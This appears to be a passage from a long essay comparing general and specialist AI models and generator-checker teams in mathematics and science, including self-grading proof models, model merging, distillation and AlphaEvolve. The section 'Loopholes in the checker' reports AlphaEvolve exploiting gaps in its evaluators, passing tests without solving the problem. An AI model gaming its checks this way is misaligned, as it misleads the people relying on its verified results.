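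The proof-writing model then had to mark its own proofs. Proof quality made up 76% of its reward, and the quality of its self-assessment made up 24%. The table shows the reward when the explanation is otherwise sound, calculated from the paper's formula.

| True quality of the proof | Mark the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Rigorous | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
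| Minor errors | Rigorous | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Rigorous | 0 |

This scheme never rewards bluffing, and it rewards the model most for finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes. After training, the model could grade its own proofs well enough to pick out the better ones. When it couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified what was wrong.

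For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best, for up to sixteen rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not the model, marked these proofs.

This is strong evidence that one model can both produce work and criticise it, and it comes from a model that competed with the best of late 2025. It greatly raises the limit on how rigorous one model can be. But the model needed help to learn to criticise itself. Its reward came from a separately trained verifier, which human experts had trained. Repeated checking also has the weakness that Singer and Garzino Demo describe. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 checks all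 miss it is about one in 850, but all 64 will miss a flaw that lies in a blind spot.

The competition results don't show whether this rigour reduces creativity, because they measure only how many problems were solved and not whether the model can find different proofs of the same problem. But the search needs some variety, since 64 identical proofs would be no better than one.

### When a model rejects its own answers

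Models without such training often give an answer and then judge it wrong when asked in a new prompt. Researchers call this the generator–validator gap. A developer could try to close it by training the model to give the answers it judges correct, but a model may rarely give a correct answer simply because people rarely use that wording. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, so training that forced their probabilities to match the model's judgement of them would penalise the model for using the more common term more often.

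Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. The corrected score of an answer *y* is

$$\log p_{\mathrm{right}}(y) - \log p_{\mathrm{wrong}}(y),$$

where the two terms are its probabilities when the prompt asks for a right answer and for a wrong one. Suppose a model asked for a noble gas says "helium" 40% of the time and "oganesson" 0.1% of the time. Asked for something that is not a noble gas, it says them 2% and 0.005% of the time. Each is twenty times as likely as a right answer than as a wrong one, so they get the same score, although one is 400 times as common. "Hydrogen", at 1% and 10%, scores far lower.

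Their training method adjusts the model until these scores rank answers in the same order as its own judgements. They tested it on three models and three tasks (following instructions, writing code and classifying things), all chosen because the models judged answers better than they produced them. Compared with the best earlier method, the correlation between the scores and the judgements rose by up to 27 points. The chance that a correct answer outranks an incorrect one rose by up to 7.3 points, and the models' judgement got no worse.

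The correction matters for creativity because it separates rare answers from wrong ones, which raters who prefer familiar answers tend to confuse. It offers a way to make a model more accurate without pushing it towards the most common answer. However, the gains are in the corrected ranking, while users see answers drawn from the uncorrected probabilities. A model could learn to rank oganesson level with helium after the correction and still answer "helium" almost every time.

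## Whether specialist models outperform general ones

Even if one model can be both inventive and careful, a specialist might still do better in its own field. The result depends heavily on which general model it is compared with. A small chemistry model may outperform a general model of the same size but not a larger one, and a specialist may do better only because it had better data. The most informative comparisons therefore start from the same base model, give both models the same amount of training, or do both.

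### General models that win at science

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that different teams built from Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's general assistant, the cosmology specialist cosmosage, and the chemistry specialist Chem-R. The general model did best in every scientific field, and its lead was clearest in physics and chemistry. Each specialist correctly answered some questions that the general model got wrong, but these were spread about equally across all fields rather than coming mainly from its own.

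The pattern was similar for models with different bases. Two specialists, one of them a chemistry model with 14 billion parameters, typically did no better in their own fields than Olmo 3 Think, a general model with 7 billion.

This doesn't mean that training a model on chemistry makes it worse at chemistry. The three Llama models shared a base but were then trained very differently, and Meta could probably put far more work into its assistant than a small research team could into a specialist. The questions may also not have tested what the specialists do best. Marjanović and colleagues themselves cite papers by the specialists' developers as evidence that small specialists can beat large general models on targeted tasks. Both findings can be true if a specialist learns the tasks its developers chose but not the whole field.

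### Gains at home and losses elsewhere

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) controlled the training more tightly. Three specialists began from the same early version of Pythia, a small open model with 410 million parameters, and each trained for 2,000 steps on code, science or fiction. A general model began from the same version and trained for 6,000 steps on an equal mixture of all three subjects, so it saw about as much of each subject as that subject's specialist did. A router also learned to combine the three specialists' predictions. The table shows each model's prediction error (loss), where lower is better.

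| | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.09 | 2.89 | 2.97 | 2.65 |
| Code specialist | 1.88 | 2.91 | 2.98 | 2.59 |
| Science specialist | 2.17 | 2.56 | 3.06 | 2.60 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.10 | 2.89 | 2.22 | 2.40 |
| General model | 1.96 | 2.64 | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| Three specialists with a router | 1.88 | 2.56 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Every specialist improved in its own field. In other fields, the specialists did worse than the starting model in five of six cases, sometimes by very little. The general model achieved 59% of the specialist's gain in code and 75% in science, but it beat the specialist in fiction, with 118% of its gain. Kumaresan attributes the fiction result to training on the other subjects, which may have kept the general model from learning the training novels too closely.

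The differences are small in practice. On code, the specialist's loss of 1.88 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 15%, compared with 14% for the general model. The three specialists combined were only 0.47% better on average than the general model, and all three had to process every token. A general model with 1.4 billion parameters, slightly more than the three specialists' total, did better than the combination.

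Kumaresan argues that no single model trained on all the data could match every specialist at once. The experiment supports this only for a general model of the same size as one specialist. Combining the specialists has a clearer advantage when data owners can't share their data, such as medical or legal records, because each owner can train a specialist privately.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists built from a 30-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Each leads in its own field and trails the others elsewhere. The two strongest overall, one for reading text in images and one for operating computer screens, had learned several fields before they specialised, while the other three had trained only in their own fields.

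### Four experts merged into one model

The best result for specialised training comes from *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026), although the study was designed to reduce the computation existing models need to process long texts. The researchers replaced the part of each network that used the most computation and trained the result to imitate the original, a process called distillation.

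They trained four copies separately, on mathematics, science, code and conversation, with 5 billion tokens each. They then combined the copies by taking a weighted average of their weights:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of copy *i* and $\lambda_i$ for its share. For comparison, they trained one general copy on 20 billion tokens of mixed data. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

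| | Llama, merged | Llama, general | Qwen, merged | Qwen, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 54 | 37 | 65 | 63 |
| HumanEval (programs) | 63 | 50 | 78 | 76 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69 | 49 | 67 | 62 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 21 | 16 | 26 | 19 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 66 | 71 | 79 | 78 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68 | 73 | 74 | 67 |

Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute the merged models' lead to the general copy having spent fewer updates on specialised material. Their list of training data doesn't support this, because the mixture gave each subject a quarter of the 20 billion tokens, the same amount each expert received.

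The same list suggests another reason for the large gap on Llama. The general copies were trained on almost exactly the Qwen experts' data, mixed in equal parts, whereas the Llama experts were trained on a different selection. The Llama comparison therefore changes the data as well as the method, and much of the jump from 37% to 54% may come from the data.

With Qwen the data did match, and the merged model still scored higher on all fourteen tests of written answers, by about four percentage points on average. Part of this lead may come from the shares $\lambda_i$, which the researchers chose by trying different values on small samples of test questions. Separate training seems to help here, but less than the Llama figures suggest.

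The merged model is also a single network, so the experiment is evidence for training specialists separately, but not for keeping them separate afterwards. Merging has the further drawback of losing some of the specialists' skill. The merged models were worse at science than the science expert, and in Kumaresan's experiment, a plain average of the three specialists kept only 35% to 48% of each one's gain.

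### When specialising pays

These results differ partly because a specialist has more to gain in a field that its base model hardly knows. Pythia had learned mostly from English, and in another of Kumaresan's experiments, specialising it in Yoruba, a West African language, cut its perplexity from 41.9 to 7.7. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.) Qwen-1.5B was already good at code, and specialising in it lowered the model's loss on code by less than 2%.

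Kumaresan fitted a line to six such experiments. If the specialists beat their base by *d* per cent on average in their own fields, combining them beats the best single specialist by about

$$0.82\,d - 2.72$$

per cent. The fit is rough. It predicts a gain of 10.1% for the experiment with code, science and fiction, where the actual gain was 7.7%. But it implies that specialists who improve on their base by less than about 3% are hardly worth combining.

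Specialist models also need enough training data. In a group of twenty specialists, those for dialogue and instruction following became worse than the base model even in their own fields, because they had too few examples. A company with a few hundred documents may therefore do better to put them in a general model's prompt than to train on them.

A good specialist is also useless if the router sends it the wrong questions. In one of three runs, the router sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist, and the perplexity stayed at 41.5. Under the generalist advantage theorem, a single model has the advantage when this kind of mistake occurs.

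Model size helps explain why specialists look better in small experiments. A network with 410 million parameters has limited capacity, so learning one subject leaves less for the others. The 1.4-billion-parameter model could learn all three subjects well enough to beat the combined specialists.

### Specialists as teachers

Some developers now train specialists only to build a better general model. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025. It trained a separate specialist for each of several fields, had the specialists write answers, and trained one general model to imitate those answers. Finally, it trained the general model on all the fields together with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the general model was only slightly worse than the specialists after the imitation stage, and that reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. It didn't publish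 the specialists' scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was.

Its next model kept the specialists but changed how the general model learns from them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist first learns to imitate good examples from its field, then trains by reinforcement learning with rewards for that field. On-policy distillation replaces the previous model's mixed round of reinforcement learning.

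In ordinary imitation, the student model studies texts that the teacher wrote. If it later makes a mistake that the teacher would never have made, it has no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each next token. For a prompt *x* and the student's answer *y*, training typically reduces

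$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token *t*. A mathematics prompt goes to the mathematics teacher and a programming prompt to the programming teacher, so no two teachers pull the student in different directions on the same prompt. The student still has to fit all their lessons into one network.

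This sum is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. So if a teacher always solves a problem the same way, a student that matches it perfectly will too. Reinforcement learning had made some of the Olmo 3 models' answers less varied, and distillation would pass such a loss of variety on to the general model. In principle, a developer could include a teacher chosen for the variety of its writing.

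DeepSeek also used separate specialists to teach different amounts of reasoning to a single model, DeepSeek-V4, rather than keeping a model for each. Users can ask it for an immediate answer, a considered one or the longest reasoning it can manage. For tasks without a simple test, the network that writes the answers also learns to grade them against written criteria, which DeepSeek could have left to a separate model.

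Other companies do something similar. Hauzenberger and colleagues report that Cohere merged specialists to make Command A, and that the model MiMo Flash V2 learned from several teachers that gave feedback on its own answers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* combines the two methods by first averaging the specialists' weights to give the student model a good start, then using the specialists as its teachers.

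This practice supports part of each side's case. DeepSeek's decision to train specialists first suggests that one round of training on everything is not always best, while its decision to combine them suggests that a team of specialists is not better for users. The companies may also have practical reasons for both choices, since separate groups of engineers can work on specialists at the same time, and one model is easier to run than a dozen.

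### Whether strength in one field means weakness in another

If specialisation were unavoidable, models that are good at mathematics should tend to be worse at something else. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that explain many test scores. In a simple version, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

$$s_{ij} \approx m_j + a_j\,g_i + b_j\,h_i.$$

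Here $m_j$ is the average score on test $j$, $g_i$ and $h_i$ are two abilities of model $i$, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ measure how much the test depends on each. If every $a_j$ is positive, a model with a high $g_i$ tends to do well on every test.

Studies of language models find one such general ability. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explained about 80% of the differences between models on common tests, and three factors about 97%. The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), along with a weaker second factor. Models that scored high on this second factor, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better at tasks that require many actions in a row and worse at vision and mathematics than their general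 ability would suggest.

More recent results are similar. Marjanović and colleagues ranked 23 models on several sets of questions, including olympiad-style mathematics and graduate-level science, and the correlation between any two rankings was above 0.9. DeepSeek's larger V4 base model also improved on the V3.2 base in most subjects, scoring higher on 21 of 24 tests. It did clearly worse only on one programming test (59.2%, down from 63.9%) and one test of Chinese school mathematics (90.9%, down from 92.6%).

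These correlations are weaker evidence against a trade-off than they look, because they mix models of very different sizes and ages. Suppose six models have the following scores.

| | Small | Small | Medium | Medium | Large | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45 | 35 | 65 | 55 | 85 | 75 |
| Writing | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 |

Among models of the same size, a model that scores ten points higher in mathematics scores ten points lower in writing. Across all six models, however, the two scores have a correlation of 0.83, because larger models are better at both subjects. A developer with a fixed budget would face a severe trade-off despite this positive correlation.

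Factor analysis therefore rules out the idea that a model good at mathematics must be bad at other things, since a larger or better-trained model can improve at both. It can't show whether a particular developer gave up some writing quality for better mathematics; only controlled training runs such as Kumaresan's can. The tests in these analyses also mostly have one right answer, so they could hardly reveal a factor for variety or originality.

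### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics is a useful test case because specialised and general systems have attempted the same kind of problem for several years. In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, which could solve only geometry problems. Its language model suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, and a separate program worked out what followed from them. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems.

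That July, its successor worked alongside AlphaProof, a system trained with reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Together they solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point below a gold medal. However, people first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

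General models did better a year later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, writing in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers.

OpenAI described its system as an experimental general reasoning model. Google used a version of its general model, Gemini, with extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. A model is called general because of what it can do, and it may still have had an enormous amount of training in mathematics. Specialist models had not fallen behind, since DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues trained to write and mark proofs, also solved five of the six problems.

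In 2026 the problems became harder and were checked less evenly. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two sets of results from OpenAI. On 20 May the company announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected this number to grow only slightly faster than *n*, as $n^{1+o(1)}$, but the model found arrangements in which it grows as a fixed power of *n* greater than 1.

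On the same day, five mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, published a shorter version of the argument, which they had checked themselves. They traced its main ideas to existing work, much of it in number theory. The argument therefore used tools from another field to answer a question about points in the plane, and supporters of general models expect breadth to help in such cases. However, nobody gave a model specialised in geometry the same problem and computing power, so the result doesn't show that a specialist would have failed.

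On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. Kallel and El Louadi describe the source only as an internal model, so it is unclear how general it was. Each result came with a computer-checked proof in Lean. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to confirm that the definitions match what mathematicians mean. OpenAI's files contain 218 definitions of their own, listed as "agent-reviewed", which means that an AI system, not a human expert, had read them.

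One of the ten results, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, soon led to a dispute. The conjecture concerns how much of a group's structure is preserved in a certain algebra built from the group. A critic objected that the groups in the proof lack a property the conjecture requires, and a mathematician at OpenAI rejected the objection. Other readers noticed that the critic's text seemed to be machine-generated. Four weeks after publication, the dispute was still unresolved, and Kallel and El Louadi take no side.

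The May result is therefore much better evidence than the August results of what a general model can do. OpenAI identified the kind of model behind it, and mathematicians read the argument themselves, so they didn't need to trust the company. The result shows that a general model can produce an important new idea and a proof that experts can verify. It doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

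### Specialising with a prompt or with training

A user can also make a general model more like a specialist by narrowing its instructions. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) tested this in *From Numbers to Judgment* with questions about 19 European property companies. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 either one general prompt or a narrow prompt for the relevant part of the analysis, such as finances or the quality of the buildings.

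The narrow prompts raised scores on numerical tasks by 15.8 percentage points. They did not reliably improve judgments, such as whether a company was close to breaking the terms of its loans, and sometimes made them worse. A single prompt containing the whole framework didn't produce the numerical gain, so the gain seems to come from leaving out material the task doesn't require. Judgments that combine several kinds of evidence may require material that a narrow prompt omits.

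Taghavi and Bhavani used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on all the tasks together, and its judgment scores rose by 14.2 points. That gain is relative to the same model before training, so it doesn't show that it became better than Claude. But one set of trained weights served every task, which suggests that specialising in a field doesn't require a separate model for each part of it.

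For creative writing, the difference between prompting and training can be much larger. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and trained human writers for passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of fifty award-winning authors. Readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

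Expert readers strongly preferred human writers to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for both style and quality when the models worked from a prompt with examples. After researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each author it was imitating, the readers preferred the model's writing, with odds ratios of 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for quality (1 would mean no preference). AI-text detectors identified 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

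This is the clearest case of specialists succeeding where a prompted general model failed. Chakrabarty and colleagues attributed much of the change to the loss of habits readers dislike, such as clichés. If post-training gave the general model those habits, fine-tuning may have helped more by removing them than by adding skill, and a developer who avoided them during post-training might need fewer specialists.

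The experiment also measured imitation, which is only part of creativity. A model that writes convincingly like one novelist may be less able to write like anyone else, and nobody tested how much its passages varied. The specialist models were trained on an author's complete works, while the general models had only what fitted in their prompts. A fairer comparison would put several whole books into a general model's prompt, which is now possible with models that accept a million tokens.

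## Whether a team of idea generators and checkers is reliable

Developers can also divide work by function instead of by subject, pairing a model that proposes ideas with a checker, which may be an ordinary program or another language model. Wrong ideas do little harm if the checker rejects them, so the team's reliability depends mostly on the checker.

### A generator with an exact checker

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, pairs a language model with an ordinary program. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, where the aim is to collect as many points as possible without including a line. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different.

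*AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the language model writes a short program that gives each point a priority. A fixed procedure, not the model, then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. An evaluator scores the result.

Suppose that, in three dimensions, the model's program puts all the points without a 2 first. The procedure collects all eight, because three different points that use only 0 and 1 can't form a line. It can't add any more, since every point with a 2 completes a line with two of them. For example, (2, 0, 1) forms a line with (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The program scores 8. The largest possible set has nine points, so the model can still improve by altering the programs that have scored best so far.

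FunSearch typically needs millions of attempts, most of which fail, but it doesn't search at random. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that FunSearch's developers could not find some of the same sets by making random changes to programs, or by using a different language model. The results are also readable. The developers noticed symmetries in the solutions and got further by searching only for symmetrical sets.

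AlphaEvolve, its successor, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines and usually needs only thousands of attempts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system selects programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to them.
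4. The system compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop starts again.

If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest-scoring programs, its database could fill up with near-copies. It can avoid this by evolving several separate populations, or by keeping the best program of each length or level of complexity. The software around the model then preserves much of the variety, so the model doesn't have to supply all of it.

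Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They found it good at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had had time to try, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

They also found that runs using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, possibly because the weaker model suggested different approaches. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, but each token cost 15 to 30 times less. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. A weak generator can be useful here because the evaluator rejects its bad ideas with little computation.

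### Loopholes in the checker

An exact checker tests only what its designer wrote down. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in their evaluators instead of solving the problem. Some gaps arose when an evaluator tested only certain points for a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. If the evaluator tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the function cos(20π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, although it falls to −1 halfway between them.

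A less strict score can sometimes guide the search better, though. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the pairs that touch is exact, but a near miss adds nothing to the count. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which rewards small improvements. A developer may therefore want a smooth score to guide the search and a strict test to decide what to accept.

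Writing a good evaluator takes expertise. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but AlphaEvolve always did much better when its users were experts in the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The people who write the evaluator are part of the team, so the team's reliability depends on them too.

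### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The proof checker Lean has far fewer loopholes than a home-made evaluator. But, as with OpenAI's results of August 2026, people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. For example, a theorem about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true whatever its conclusion, because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A contradiction like this can be hard to spot in a long formal statement.

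OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, depends on this kind of check. In September 2026, the company announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that solutions can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) says that later that month, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report and still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

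Lean also doesn't check whether anyone understands a result or whether it is worth having, as *Flood and Harvest* showed with its disguised version of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) report the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people who obtain proofs by prompting an AI often can't answer questions about them or give talks. This leads to fewer seminars and collaborations. Chuma and colleagues propose their own memory technology as part of the remedy. A team that proves only true theorems is therefore reliable in a narrow sense, but it can still leave most of a mathematician's work undone.

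### A chain of three systems

Georgiev and colleagues connected AlphaEvolve to two other Google systems to go from finding a pattern to proving it. They worked on grids of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side. The problem was to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction.

AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many primes. Deep Think, a reasoning system, then derived a formula for the number of points in it. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, this number is

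$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

For *p* = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and a direct count gives the same number. The researchers compared the formula with such counts for several primes, which catches many mistakes but doesn't prove the formula. For one construction, a third system, AlphaProof, translated Deep Think's proof into Lean.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve and Deep Think again produced a construction and a proof, but the proof used the theory of elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. Deep Think also had only an approximate formula this time, so the researchers couldn't compare it with counts. Because neither automatic check would work, they had to check the proof by hand.

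This is a good example of specialised systems working together. Each contributed something the others lacked: a search through programs, an argument in ordinary language, and an exact check. But two of the three are built around general language models, so it isn't evidence that narrow models are better than general ones.

### When the checker is a language model

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack an easy, clear test of whether an idea is right. In those fields, a team either waits for an experiment or relies on the judgement of a person or another language model.

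Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a research topic, access to the literature and some tools, but no scientific ideas. A new agent reviewed every result, and the agents used proofs or calculations where they could. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review it all.

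They found no major scientific error in what they had checked so far, but they don't claim that everything is correct or new. How reassuring this is depends on how much they checked and how they chose it. For example, if one result in twenty were wrong, a random sample of thirty would still have a 21% chance of containing no errors.

People remain the final checkers in this arrangement, and they are much slower than the agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

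### How strict a checker has to be

Even a checker that is usually right can let through mostly bad ideas if good ones are rare. Suppose a share *s* of all ideas are sound, and the checker passes a share *a* of the sound ideas and a share *f* of the unsound ones. The share of accepted ideas that are sound is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,f}.$$

The table applies this to 100,000 ideas. The figures are invented, and every checker in it passes 90% of sound ideas.

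| Ideas that are sound | Unsound ideas each checker passes | Checkers | Sound ideas accepted | Unsound ideas accepted | Accepted ideas that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | One | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 5% | Two, with independent errors | 810 | 248 | 77% |
| 1% | 5% | Two, where half of the first one's false passes also fool the second | 810 | 2,599 | 24% |
| 1% | 5% | Two that make the same errors | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
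| 1% | 0.1% | One | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | One | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | One | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A second checker is very valuable if its errors are independent of the first one's, and worthless if it makes the same errors. Partial overlap is closer to the worthless case than one might expect. When half of the first checker's false passes also fool the second, the share of sound ideas rises only from 15% to 24%. (The second checker catches the other half at its usual rate of 95%.)

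The last two rows are for a bolder generator. If it produces sound ideas a tenth as often, the checker has to let through a tenth as many unsound ones to give the same reliability. This is a problem for Singer and Garzino Demo, who want bold models most in fields where the evidence is unclear, because those fields tend to lack strict checkers.

Repeated attempts make a lenient checker even less reliable. Suppose a problem has no solution, and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers at random. The chance that it has accepted at least one wrong answer is 64% after twenty attempts and above 99% after a hundred. A search like AlphaEvolve's can do worse, because it builds on whatever scored well, including programs that exploit a loophole.

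### Whether different models make different mistakes

Marjanović and colleagues tested how much errors overlap across their 23 models, which came from several developers and ranged from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

One study compared how close two models were in accuracy with how often they answered the same questions correctly, and found a correlation of 0.931. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because two models that each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly must have at least 80 correct answers in common. Wrong answers are more informative, and similar accuracy was only a weak guide to whether two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions, with a correlation of 0.384.

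That result is encouraging for teams of models because it suggests that two strong models need not fail in the same way, but it doesn't show how often they do. Some agreement is also due to chance. If two models each pick one of three wrong options at random, they agree a third of the time.

The developer's name was a poor guide to which models made similar errors. DeepSeek-V4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models made very similar errors, while Alibaba's older Qwen3 models made errors unlike those of Qwen3.5. Someone who wants an independent checker therefore has to compare the models' mistakes. The comparison covers only the answers models give, not how they judge each other's work. A model will probably accept a wrong answer that it would have chosen itself, but it can also answer a question correctly and still miss a mistake in another model's reasoning.

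### Why adding models often lowers the score

Marjanović and colleagues then built teams from these models, choosing members by size, accuracy, variety of answers and several other criteria. They selected each team's final answer using a router, a majority vote or a language model that judged the answers in a knockout tournament.

Larger teams were more likely to include at least one model with the right answer, but they chose badly among the answers. Adding models nearly always lowered the team's score, often below that of its best member. Using another language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge did not make the teams much more stable, though a stronger judge might have done better.

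Voting can fail like this even when the models' errors are independent. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and two others answer 50% correctly. A majority vote of the three is right only 65% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the strong one. Combining models that make different mistakes helps only if the models are also accurate enough, or if the better model gets more weight.

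A vote among one model's answers avoids this problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, voting over five answers instead of using one raised the best single-model score from 29.4% to 32.2%. Few mixed teams beat their best member, and most of those that did used models from a single family, such as Google's Gemma 4. This is evidence against the claim that more varied teams do better, at least on questions that have one right answer but no exact checker.

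Marjanović and colleagues' review shows that earlier research on teams is mixed. Some studies found that running more copies of one model kept improving its results. Others found that teams need different models or prompts to keep improving, and still others found that too much variety hurts reasoning. Only two of the router studies they reviewed reported large gains over the best single model.

### A team small enough to inspect

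Dividing a task into steps is different from asking several models the same question. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied dividing a task with networks of about 12,000 parameters, small enough to test on every possible input. The task was to find the last digit of *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, where each letter is a single digit. For 7 × 8 + 3 × 4 = 68, the answer is 8.

Ootani compared a single model trained on 160 examples of the whole task with a pipeline of two specialists trained on 80 examples each. One specialist learned to find the last digit of a product, and the other the last digit of a sum. For 7 × 8 + 3 × 4, the first turns 7 × 8 into 6 and 3 × 4 into 2, and the second adds them to get 8. Ootani ran each experiment ten times at two strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small.

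| | Single model | Single model that also writes out the steps | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker weight decay | 20% | 27% | 70% |
| Stronger weight decay | 21% | 31% | 89% |

The pipeline beat the single model by 50 and 68 percentage points because its examples covered more of what it had to learn. A set of 160 examples covers only 1.6% of the 10,000 combinations of four digits, while 80 examples cover 80% of the 100 pairs of digits. Teaching the single model to write out the two products and their sum barely helped, which rules out the extra supervision as the main explanation.

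The single model was large enough for the task, though, since it learned to do it almost perfectly with 4,000 examples. The pipeline needed far less data, but the single model could learn to do everything the pipeline could.

The pipeline was also fragile in most runs. In one run, it was right 97% of the time when the second specialist had to add two digits it had seen together in training, but only 10% of the time, about chance, when the pair was new. That specialist had memorised its examples instead of learning to add. The gap closed in only two runs, where the specialist had learned a general rule.

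A real team faces the same risk whenever one model passes work to another. A specialist that scores very well on its own test may fail on unfamiliar input from another model, so developers need to test each part on what the other parts produce. A checker that could add correctly would have caught these mistakes, but a second copy trained on the same 80 sums might not have.

### Splitting a doctor's decision into roles

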